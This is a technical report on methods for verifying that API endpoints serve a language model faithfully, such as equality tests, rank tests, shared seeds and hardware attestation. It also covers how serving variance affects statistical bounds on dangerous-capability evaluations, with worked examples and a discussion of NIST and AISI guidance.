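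The second measure is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + provider only + Moonshot only)

Here "both" is the number of requests on which both endpoints called a tool, and the other two terms count the requests on which only one did. If both called a tool on 80 requests, the provider alone on 10 and Moonshot alone on 20, the score is 160/190, or 84%. Even a perfect copy would score below 100%, because random sampling can make the same model decide differently on the same request. The provider's score should therefore be compared with the score that Moonshot's API gets when tested against itself.

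OpenAI published a compatibility test for gpt-oss that also concentrates on the format of replies and on tool calls. It repeats each task several times and measures how many tasks succeed at least once and how many succeed every time. OpenAI says to expect no invalid requests and more than 90% on both measures. The second measure is much stricter, because if each attempt succeeds 98% of the time, only about 90% of tasks will succeed five times in a row.

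These suites work well for detecting the template and parser faults that ruin agent tests, and they help engineers work out roughly where the fault is. But they measure whether the model's output is in the right form, so a weaker model that formats its calls correctly could pass. For this reason, OpenAI recommends running ordinary benchmarks as well.

### Comparing samples of text

The simplest way to try to identify a model is to ask it what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models 500 times each. The models could often give their family name or developer, but their answers about size or precision were right less than 5% of the time. Adding a line to the system prompt saying the model was Llama often changed the answer.

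Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 training samples from each version of four models. Accuracy on new text ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so 8-bit rounding left almost no detectable trace in the text. The same kind of classifier can separate different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time.

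Statistical tests look for smaller differences by comparing many replies to the same prompts. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced model equality testing, which uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

*x* and *x′* are two independent replies from the reference deployment, *y* and *y′* are two from the endpoint, and E means the average over many pairs. The function *k* measures similarity, which in Cai and colleagues' version is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. If the endpoint and the reference deployment behave identically, a reply from one is on average as similar to a reply from the other as two replies from the same one are to each other, and the three terms cancel.

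Suppose a prompt has a one-token answer. The reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and the endpoint 60% of the time, and otherwise both answer "no". Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the endpoint match with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The result is:

0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

A test uses a limited sample of replies, so chance alone will make the discrepancy slightly different from zero. To find out how different, the evaluator pools all the replies, divides them at random into two groups, and recalculates the discrepancy. The evaluator does this 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled discrepancy is at least as large as the original. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the evaluator reports a difference.

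Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. The test could not show whether quantization, another setting or a bug caused the differences, and the endpoints may have changed since then.

Their test can also miss real differences. Cai and colleagues used it to look for 8-bit quantization with 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, its chance of detecting the change (its statistical power) stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would report a difference between identical endpoints 5% of the time, so this one was doing hardly better than chance. It worked better on larger models, but its power fell when only some of the replies came from the quantized copy.

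The test needs only text, so an evaluator who has no reference copy of a closed model can save replies in August and compare them with new ones in October. That would reveal a change between the two dates, but not a fault present on both.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that makes better use of the reference copy. For each prompt, the evaluator requests one reply from the endpoint and generates many from the reference copy on their own machine, which costs less than paying a provider for them.

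The evaluator then scores how unlikely each reply is under the reference model. At each position, the reference model ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability, with 1 for the most likely. The score is the average logarithm of the reply's token ranks. For a five-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 5, the score is (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 0 + 1.61) / 5, or 0.46. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and found that this one best separated a model from its altered copies.

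The test then ranks the endpoint's reply among the reference replies to the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If the reply scores higher than 83 of 100 reference replies, its position is 0.83. When the endpoint and the reference are identical, a reply is equally likely to fall anywhere, so positions from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A damaged copy tends to produce more surprising tokens, which would push the positions towards 1.

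The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the positions are:

ω² = 1 / (12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1) / (2n) − r(i) )²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r(i)* is the *i*th lowest position. With five prompts, perfectly even positions would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares two sets of made-up results.

| Positions | ω² | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, 0.28, 0.55, 0.68, 0.93 | 0.02 | No difference detected |
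| 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.51 | Difference detected |

For five prompts, chance produces a value above about 0.44 only 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on quantized models, fine-tuned models, models with a hidden system prompt that weakened their safeguards, and completely different models. With the same number of paid requests, it had higher power than the MMD test in every setting. One comparison mixed replies from the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights and a 4-bit copy in varying proportions. On real commercial endpoints, the method's results mostly agreed with those of other tests, and it was less affected by small differences in sampling settings than tests that compare the text directly.

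Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. A simpler test of the average position gives a rough estimate of how many. If a change moves the average from 0.5 to 0.6, about 65 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it moves the average only to 0.55, about 260 prompts are needed for the same chance, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. A fault that affects one request in six, as Anthropic's routing bug did at its peak, would therefore take about 36 times as many prompts to detect as the same fault would if it affected every request.

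Repeated checks also produce false alarms. An evaluator who tests a healthy endpoint every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the 0.1% level, the chance is about 5%, but each check then needs more prompts to detect the same fault.

Which prompts a test uses matters as much as how many it uses. Zhu and colleagues used everyday chat prompts, with replies of at most 30 tokens, to choose their scoring method. Tests on such short text could easily miss a cache fault that appears only in long coding sessions.

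### Token probabilities and shared seeds

An evaluator can detect much smaller changes if the API returns token probabilities. Suppose a token's probability after a certain prompt falls from 52.5% to 51.5%. An evaluator who could only count how often the token appears would need about 39,000 replies from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

The API may instead report the logarithm of the probability, which falls by about 0.02. If numerical noise also has a standard deviation of 0.02, averaging 25 requests reduces the typical error to 0.004. The change is then 3.5 times the typical error of the difference between two such averages. Each request needs only one token of output, so an evaluator can easily repeat the check every day.

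That calculation assumes that the noise in each request is independent. Requests sent in the same minute may have similar errors, so the evaluator should spread requests over several hours and measure for a week or two before drawing any conclusion.

The main limitation is access to token probabilities. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Together and Cohere returned only one per position, and Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. Tracking probabilities also can't reveal a fault present from the first day unless the evaluator has a reference copy to compare with.

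*DiFR* is one of several recent attempts to verify inference despite numerical noise. It uses the fact that engines sample tokens with random numbers computed from a starting number called the seed. If the provider and the evaluator use the same seed and sampling method, they should draw the same token at almost every position. Numerical noise changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so a different token where the reference had no near tie is strong evidence of a different configuration.

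The evaluator runs the provider's reply through the reference copy and calculates, for each position, which token the copy would have drawn after the same preceding text. This avoids generating the whole text again, and one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. In *DiFR*'s experiments, about 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit quantization from faithful serving almost without error. The deterministic engines described earlier could make the check stricter, since two correct copies would then agree exactly. But the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples, and an evaluator outside the company cannot run the check on a closed model.

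### Trusted hardware

A dishonest provider could recognise audit queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones, and no test of the replies alone can fully rule this out. Trusted hardware provides evidence that does not depend on the replies.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter. When it starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software loaded into it. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the software had changed. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the expected software. This process is called attestation. If the attested software also hashes the model's weights before loading them, the evaluator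 can confirm which weights are in use.

A certificate covers a real test only if the encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. Otherwise, the provider could show a certificate from one server and answer the test from another. The expected hash also has to come from someone the evaluator trusts, such as a developer who has published the serving software.

Attestation can establish that a particular program loaded particular weights, but not that the program works. It would not have caught Anthropic's compiler bug, because the servers were running exactly the software Anthropic had installed. The misrouting of August 2025 might have been easier to catch, since the servers for the longer context window were configured differently and could have produced a different hash.

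Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising, but note that providers would have to adopt it. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the model's weights. These proofs would not require trust in a chip manufacturer, but they still take a great deal of extra computation for large models.

### Access, cost and blind spots

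| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version names and fingerprints | An API that reports them | Almost none | Bugs, and changes the provider does not report |
| Conformance suite | Ordinary access and the developer's results | Up to several thousand requests | Weaker answers in the correct format |
| Model equality testing | Text from the endpoint, and a reference copy or old replies | Repeated replies to each prompt | Slight quantization, rare faults |
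| Rank-based uniformity test | A reference copy, and text from the endpoint | One paid reply per prompt, many local ones | Rare faults, and faults that need long contexts |
| Tracking token probabilities | An API that returns them | One output token per request | Faults present from the start, tool-call errors |
| Shared seeds (*DiFR*) | A reference copy, the seed and the sampling method | Local processing of a few hundred tokens | Faults that the prompts do not trigger |
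| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation | Mostly falls on the provider | Bugs in the approved software |

An evaluator of an open-weight model on a rented endpoint can sensibly combine a conformance suite, which covers tool calls and templates, with the rank test, which covers the model's choice of words. An evaluator of a closed model has fewer options and will usually have to compare the endpoint's replies with its past replies or with those from a second channel.

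### How much a detected difference matters

None of these methods measures how far a capability score has moved. With enough prompts, they can detect changes that have no practical effect. Suppose a harmless software difference moves the average position in the rank test from 0.50 to 0.51. With 10,000 prompts, that shift is 3.5 times the typical random error. The test would almost certainly report a difference, even though the model might be just as good at hacking as before.

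A dangerous ability can also change a lot when the score on a convenient test changes only a little. Between the two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose by 5 points, while the CyberGym score rose by more than 30. An evaluator who had checked only Humanity's Last Exam might have assumed that the old cyber results were still roughly right.

An identity test is most useful for deciding when to repeat the capability test. If it clearly indicates a change, the evaluator should run the original questions again on the endpoint and compare each answer with the earlier one. Until then, the old score applies only to the period before the change. If nobody knows when the change happened, the score applies only up to the last identity check that the endpoint passed.

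## Calculating whether a verdict survives

After testing a model, an evaluator compares its score with a threshold. Suppose that ruling out a capability requires a score below 50%, and the model answers 200 questions once each and gets 88 right, or 44%. Whether the 6-point gap is wide enough depends on how far that score could be from the figure the evaluator is trying to estimate.

### The error model

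Three kinds of error contribute to the uncertainty:

squared standard error = item variance / n + run variance / (nK) + serving variance / S

Here *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of times the model answers each one, and *S* is the number of independent serving set-ups that share those runs.

**Item variance** measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, so another 200 questions on the same subject might have been easier or harder. **Run variance** measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary, averaged over all questions. **Serving variance** measures how much the model's underlying average differs between set-ups. A set-up is a combination of engine, precision, hardware and settings, so two endpoints that run the same faulty release of vLLM count as one.

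Miller (2024) derived the first two terms in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A second run then cuts the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same levelling off in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, which covers hacking tests that several governments' AI institutes ran together. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task but hardly fell further with ten.

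The serving term doesn't depend on the number of questions, *n*, or the number of runs, *K*, so increasing either doesn't change it. An engine that lowers the score by 3 points on a test of 200 questions also lowers it by 3 points on a test of 20,000.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the same effect for other choices in a test's set-up, namely the wording of prompts and the AI model used as a grader. In two applications, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small. The usual 95% intervals also contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around a figure that was slightly wrong.

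Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how relying on a single AI grader limits a test's reliability. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one grader with 77. One grader could not meet a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of questions. Neither Messing nor Anand measured serving variance, but the same algebra applies because a serving set-up, like a grader, affects every question in the test.

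Part of the difference between engines shrinks on a longer test, because rounding turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes mostly cancel over many questions. A fuller formula gives them a separate term, divided by both *n* and *S*. The serving variance covers the differences that remain, such as the effect of a repetition penalty that lowers the whole score.

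An evaluator with only one set-up can't estimate serving variance from their own results and has to use a figure from published comparisons. With several set-ups, they can subtract the run-to-run variance from the observed variance in scores across set-ups. If five set-ups have scores with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and repeated runs on any one set-up have a standard deviation of 2 points, serving accounts for a standard deviation of about √(3.6² − 2²), or 3 points. An estimate from five set-ups is rough, with a typical error of about a third.

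Estimates of run variance can also be wrong. Anand sent requests through a service that stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of repeated requests returned an exact copy of an old answer, which made the graders seem perfectly consistent. Anand found the fault only because the logs recorded an identifier for each reply.

The item term assumes the questions are independent. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. A virology test with ten questions on each pathogen could have the same problem.

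### What the ordinary calculation covers

For right-or-wrong answers in a single run, item variance and run variance add up to p(1 − p), where *p* is the score. In the hypothetical case:

standard error = √(0.44 × 0.56 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability only needs to know how high the true figure could be, so the relevant limit is a one-sided 95% upper bound:

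upper bound = 44 + 1.645 × 3.5 = 49.8%

This is below 50%, so the evaluator reports a rule-out.

The calculation treats the 200 questions as a sample from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been included.

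The item term drops out for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test. If scores from repeated runs of the hypothetical test have a standard deviation of 2 points, the upper bound for benchmark accuracy is 44 + 1.645 × 2, or 47.3%, while the bound for generalized accuracy stays at 49.8%. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

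Capability thresholds describe abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so a verdict usually requires generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a model has passed a mark on a fixed set of questions, such as human experts' average score, but the evaluator would still have to argue that the questions represent the ability.

The balance between item and run variance also affects whether a testing budget is better used on more questions or on more runs of each question. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On simple questions about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Extra questions would therefore help more on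 the first set, and extra runs more on the second.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the run variance, because this can move the variance into the item term, where repeated runs can't reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, the item variance triples.

### Adding the serving term

Now suppose that the evaluator's endpoint is one of many the model could have run on, and that scores on such endpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points from serving alone. With one set-up, the calculation becomes:

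standard error = √(3.5² + 3²) = 4.6 points

upper bound = 44 + 1.645 × 4.6 = 51.6%

The rule-out fails, even though the model and its answers haven't changed. With 200 questions and one run, a serving standard deviation of 1 point is enough to raise the bound to 50%.

The table compares ways to improve the test. It assumes that the score stays at 44% and that the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points for one run of 200 questions.

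| Design | Answers to collect | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run, 1 set-up | 200 | 4.6 | 51.6% |
| 200 questions, 10 runs, 1 set-up | 2,000 | 4.2 | 50.9% |
| 2,000 questions, 1 run, 1 set-up | 2,000 | 3.2 | 49.3% |
| 200 questions, 10 runs shared by 5 set-ups | 2,000 | 3.2 | 49.3% |
| Unlimited questions, 1 set-up | – | 3.0 | 48.9% |

Ten runs on one set-up are not enough to support a rule-out, but spreading them over five set-ups restores it. Using 2,000 questions on a single set-up would also restore it, but writing 1,800 more virology questions would cost far more than renting four more endpoints. However long the test, the serving term alone is 1.645 × 3, or 4.9 points, so a score above 45.1% from one set-up could not support a rule-out.

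With the original 200 questions, one run and one set-up, the highest score that still supports a rule-out depends on the serving standard deviation:

| Serving standard deviation | Highest score that passes | Margin below the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 44% | 6 points |
| 3 points | 42% | 8 points |
| 5 points | 39.5% | 10.5 points |
| 10 points | 32.5% | 17.5 points |

Published comparisons give only a rough idea of which row applies. When Pape and colleagues ran the same weights on six implementations, the typical gap between the best and worst was about 3.3 points, or a standard deviation of a little over 1 point. Commercial endpoints vary more. Artificial Analysis' accuracy scores for ten providers of gpt-oss-120b in November 2026 had a standard deviation of about 8% of the reference score, or about 4 points for a model that would score 47% when served properly.

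A standard deviation also works best when errors follow a bell curve, and serving errors often don't. Most GLM-5.3 endpoints were within 5% of the reference, but the worst scored 33% below it. A model that scored 44% on that endpoint would score about 66% on the reference, far above any bound in these tables. The serving term is a reasonable allowance only for the small differences that remain after an endpoint has passed its checks.

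### When the size of the loss is known

If the evaluator knows how much an endpoint lowers the score, they should correct the score, because treating a known loss as random error implies that it could equally well have been a gain. If the endpoint in the hypothetical case loses 3 points, the corrected score is 47%, and the ordinary standard error of 3.5 points gives an upper bound of about 52.8%. This is higher than the 51.6% from treating the loss as random error, because the correction raises the upper bound by the full 3 points, making it harder to rule out the capability.

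The best way to measure such a loss is to give the same questions to the endpoint and to the reference deployment. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this method to test whether an optimised copy of a model has become less accurate, and compares it to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. Both copies tend to do worse on the same questions, so much of the item variance cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other.

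Suppose the evaluator compares the two deployments on 500 public questions, and 12% of the answers are right on one deployment and wrong on the other. The measured loss then has a standard error of about √(0.12 / 500), or 1.5 percentage points. Including that uncertainty raises the upper bound to 53.3%. The correction is less reliable the more the public questions differ from the hazard test, because a quantized copy can do well on competition mathematics and still lose a third of its ability on long software tasks. If the evaluator can run the hazard test on the reference deployment, they should use that score.

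### A verdict with a wide margin

A model that scored 25% on the same 200 questions would be in a much safer position.

| Calculation | Upper bound, score of 44% | Upper bound, score of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No serving term | 49.8% | 30.0% |
| Serving standard deviation of 3 points | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| Known loss of 3 points | 52.8% | 33.2% |

The second verdict would fail only if the serving standard deviation reached about 15 points. Few measured differences between engines or 4-bit copies are close to that large. An evaluator with this result could reasonably accept an ordinary commercial endpoint if the logs contained no sign of a serious fault.

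Long agent tasks are an exception because each step adds another chance of failure. If 1% of tool calls were fatal in runs of 50 calls, a model that scored 25% would have scored about 41% with working tool calls, and the upper bound would be just under 50%. At a failure rate of 2%, the corrected score would be 69%. A 25-point margin on an agent test is therefore weak evidence until the evaluator has checked how the failed runs ended.

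### The most the weights can do

Spreading runs over several set-ups improves the estimate of how the model performs on a typical one. That estimate is useful to a customer, but an attacker with open weights will use whichever set-up works best.

Suppose the evaluator runs the 200 questions once on each of five set-ups and gets 39%, 42%, 44%, 45% and 50%. The average is 44%, and its upper bound for a typical set-up is 49.6%, which would support a rule-out. But one set-up scored 50%, and that result alone has an upper bound of 55.8%. Adding more low-scoring set-ups would lower the average without making the weights less dangerous.

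The evaluator should start from a deployment that has reproduced the developer's results, and treat any set-up that scores higher as a possible improvement. The highest of several scores is partly luck. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five identical set-ups would on average score 2.3 points above their true level. To remove this bias, the evaluator can choose the best set-up with one group of runs and then score it with new ones. The new runs are unnecessary if the highest score from the first group is safely below the threshold.

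Finding a model's maximum capability also takes a large enough token budget, not just good serving. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends plotting an agent's score against the number of tokens it may use. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. In AISI's tests, about 8% of narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

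A statistical upper bound around such a score would therefore be misleading, because it describes only the uncertainty at that budget. To rule out a capability, the evaluator needs the bound at a budget where the score has leveled off, or at the largest budget a realistic attacker could afford.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of the April preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on rented chips with the developer's settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score. CAISI was comparing models rather than ruling out a dangerous capability, but the same questions about error apply.

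CAISI combined nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning into one estimate of ability. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 (95% confidence interval), GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46, Claude Opus 4.6 999 ± 27, and GPT-5.5 1260 ± 28. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

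The interval of ±28 is narrow. If the model had an even chance of solving a task at 800, it would have about a 54% chance at 828. The published formula has terms for ability and difficulty but none for how the model was served, so the interval can't cover a fault that affected all of DeepSeek's runs. Such a fault would have lowered the estimate of 800 without much changing the interval's width.

A small fault would matter on this scale. For tasks in the middle of the range, a drop in success from 47% to 44% corresponds to about 22 points, which is most of the stated margin. CAISI's check reduces the risk of such a fault but doesn't eliminate it, because with the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond it can confirm a match only to within about 4 percentage points.

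The main conclusion is still fairly secure. To match Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's model would have needed three times the odds of success, for example 70% on tasks where it scored 44%. A serving fault large enough to cause that difference would probably have shown up on GPQA Diamond, where the model scored 90%. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is less secure because the two models' intervals already overlap.

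### Whether a question-and-answer check covers agents

A matching GPQA Diamond score can't validate an agent's score on hacking tasks, because the model answers GPQA Diamond questions without tools, a long exchange of messages or a computer to work on.

CAISI guarded against one common fault by preserving the model's reasoning between steps, but it had no equally good check for tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs. CAISI notes that the scores it measures on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, agent software and token budget. CAISI therefore could not have told from a score below the developer's whether anything was wrong.

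The machine an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later adopted the post's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks should need, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

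Seah and colleagues found plainer faults in their hacking tests. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task, where a network error had stopped the agent from downloading a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Matching a published agent score would be a more relevant check, but it would need repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench Verified with three models and two kinds of agent software. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. With only one run, a score within 3 points of the published one could easily hide a real loss, and a 3-point difference could be due to chance.

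CAISI reported a score of 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark of 285 hacking challenges. If that score came from one run of every challenge, the verdict that it falls below a 50% mark would survive even a serving standard deviation of 10 points. However, CAISI tested only a subset and estimated the overall result with its statistical model, which adds an error that the calculation leaves out. It also limited each attempt to 1 million weighted tokens. CAISI's weighting differs from AISI's simple count, but AISI's results suggest that a larger budget could well have raised the score. On this evidence, the score can fairly be compared with those of other models tested under the same conditions, but it is a poor upper limit on what the weights can do.

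### Whether prompts and token budgets matter more

The measurements partly support the objection that serving is a minor concern next to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing budgets.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators normally use, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The extra tokens helped a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the average gain was 11.7 points, but this was measured on only 12 tasks, and gains varied widely between models. On AISI's 71 narrow hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

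Reasoning effort can matter even more. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 agent tasks at low, medium and high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from low to high, while GPT-5.4's score never changed by more than 3.7. Changing the prompt had smaller effects in Seah and colleagues' tests. Asking one model to reason in a prescribed way lowered its score on a set of hacking tasks from 67.5% to 62.0%.

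| Change | Effect on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Elicitation** | |
| Larger token budget, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 |
| Larger token budget, FrontierMath | 11.7 |
| Larger token budget, TerminalBench | 1.3 |
| Larger token budget, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 |
| Repeated submissions, five benchmarks | 6.4 to 17.3 |
| Low to high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6 |
| Different prompt, hacking tasks | 5.5 |
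| **Serving and test machines** | |
| Different engine, same weights | typically 3.3, at most 16.6 |
| Well-made 4-bit copy, reasoning tests | usually under 2 |
| Earlier reasoning dropped between steps | 2 to 23 |
| Different machine resources for an agent | 6 |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they can only be compared roughly. A well-configured endpoint usually lowers a score by a few points at most, while a restrictive budget or low reasoning effort can lower it by more than ten. The gains from repeated submissions also depend on how generous the scoring is, since McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. That scoring is a better match for an attacker who can tell whether an exploit worked than for one who has to trust the model's first answer.

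If the two kinds of error were random and independent, the objection would be very strong. Suppose elicitation error has a standard deviation of 6 points and serving error has a standard deviation of 3. Their combined standard deviation is √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 points. Removing the serving error would only reduce this to 6, so an evaluator with limited money should work on elicitation.

Weak elicitation and poor serving both usually lower a score, and losses in the same direction add up in full. If the hypothetical model scored 44% after losing 6 points to a tight token budget and 3 to a poor endpoint, its true score would be 53%. If the evaluator had allowed a 6-point margin for elicitation, that alone would have been just enough to bring the measured score to the threshold, before counting the serving loss.

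Serving faults can also undo an evaluator's elicitation work. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain, 21.7 points, came between medium and high effort, so a model that sensitive would have lost most of the benefit on an endpoint like Azure's in August 2025, which ran every request at medium. Losing tools can also make a model use more of its token budget. When Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool on one set of hacking tasks, the models found ways around it, but one used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. An engine that discards valid tool calls could therefore exhaust a budget that would otherwise have been ample.

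Evaluators know which prompt and budget they chose, and many report them, but they seldom state a margin for serving. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the error due to prompts, temperature and their interactions, let alone serving. In Anand's audit of papers that used AI graders, only about one in five stated whether the evaluation was repeated. An evaluator who leaves serving out of the margin in effect treats its contribution as zero, which is harmless for the model that scored 25% but wrong for the one that scored 44%.

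## What evaluators should require and record

Official guidance on testing language models now covers how the models are served, mostly as a detail to record. Evaluators still have to decide for themselves what to require from a host and how long a result stays valid.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are preliminary and voluntary, and cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

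One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), goes through the draft practice by practice. NIST asks evaluators to document their settings, to consider publishing per-question results as well as the average, and to qualify their claims. NIST also points out that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, which can both shift results systematically. An unmeasured serving shift is the same kind of systematic error.

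NIST's draft presents the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. They also found that agents often handled API timeouts and malformed replies well. If that is true of other agents, a failed tool call will usually waste some time and tokens without ending the run.

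In November, NIST opened a second draft for comment, this one on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a comment deadline of 22 February. (SI stands for super intelligence.) Serving matters in these studies too, because if the endpoint changes halfway through a study that lasts for weeks, the change will affect some participants and not others.

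*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the most direct official advice on serving. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The Network completed it in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

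The Network warns that providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". It lists causes including quantization, engine bugs, badly configured chat templates and changes by the provider. It asks evaluators to record the provider and anything they know about how it serves the model. It considers evaluators who host a model themselves particularly at risk, and advises them to try a small set of questions first, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any substantial difference.

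That check can miss a large drop in score, because the Network suggests only about two to five questions for this first set. A model that should score 80% but has fallen to 60% on a bad endpoint would still get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time. Five questions are enough to expose empty replies or a broken template, but confirming a score takes hundreds.

The Network also leaves tests of AI agents to other documents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Serving faults can do the most damage in these tests.

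### CAISI's search for a host

In February 2026, NIST asked which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI, its centre for evaluating advanced AI. According to *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (NIST, 2026), the host should offer new models within a few business days of their release, run them accurately (including for reasoning and tool calls), and keep no data from the requests. The host must also have "a validation checklist in place to test that models are served correctly".

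NIST didn't specify what the checklist should contain, and some of its other requirements make accuracy harder to achieve. Providers make the most mistakes in a model's first days. NIST also wanted capacity to grow with demand, without having to reserve all of it in advance. That probably means sharing servers with other customers, whose traffic changes the batch size.

The notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything. NIST expected to ask for quotations by the end of March and to award a contract by the end of June. It closed the notice on 16 March, and there seems to be no public record of an award. According to NIST, CAISI has continued to evaluate open-weight models since then, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

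### What to report for each kind of access

Pape and colleagues give the most specific reporting advice, which depends on how much of the serving the evaluator controls.

| Access | What to report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | Engine and version, exact model files and precision, hardware, sampling settings, handling of the prompt and chat template, and relevant optimisations |
| Managed service | Provider, exact model name, test date, all API settings, and any revision number or system fingerprint |
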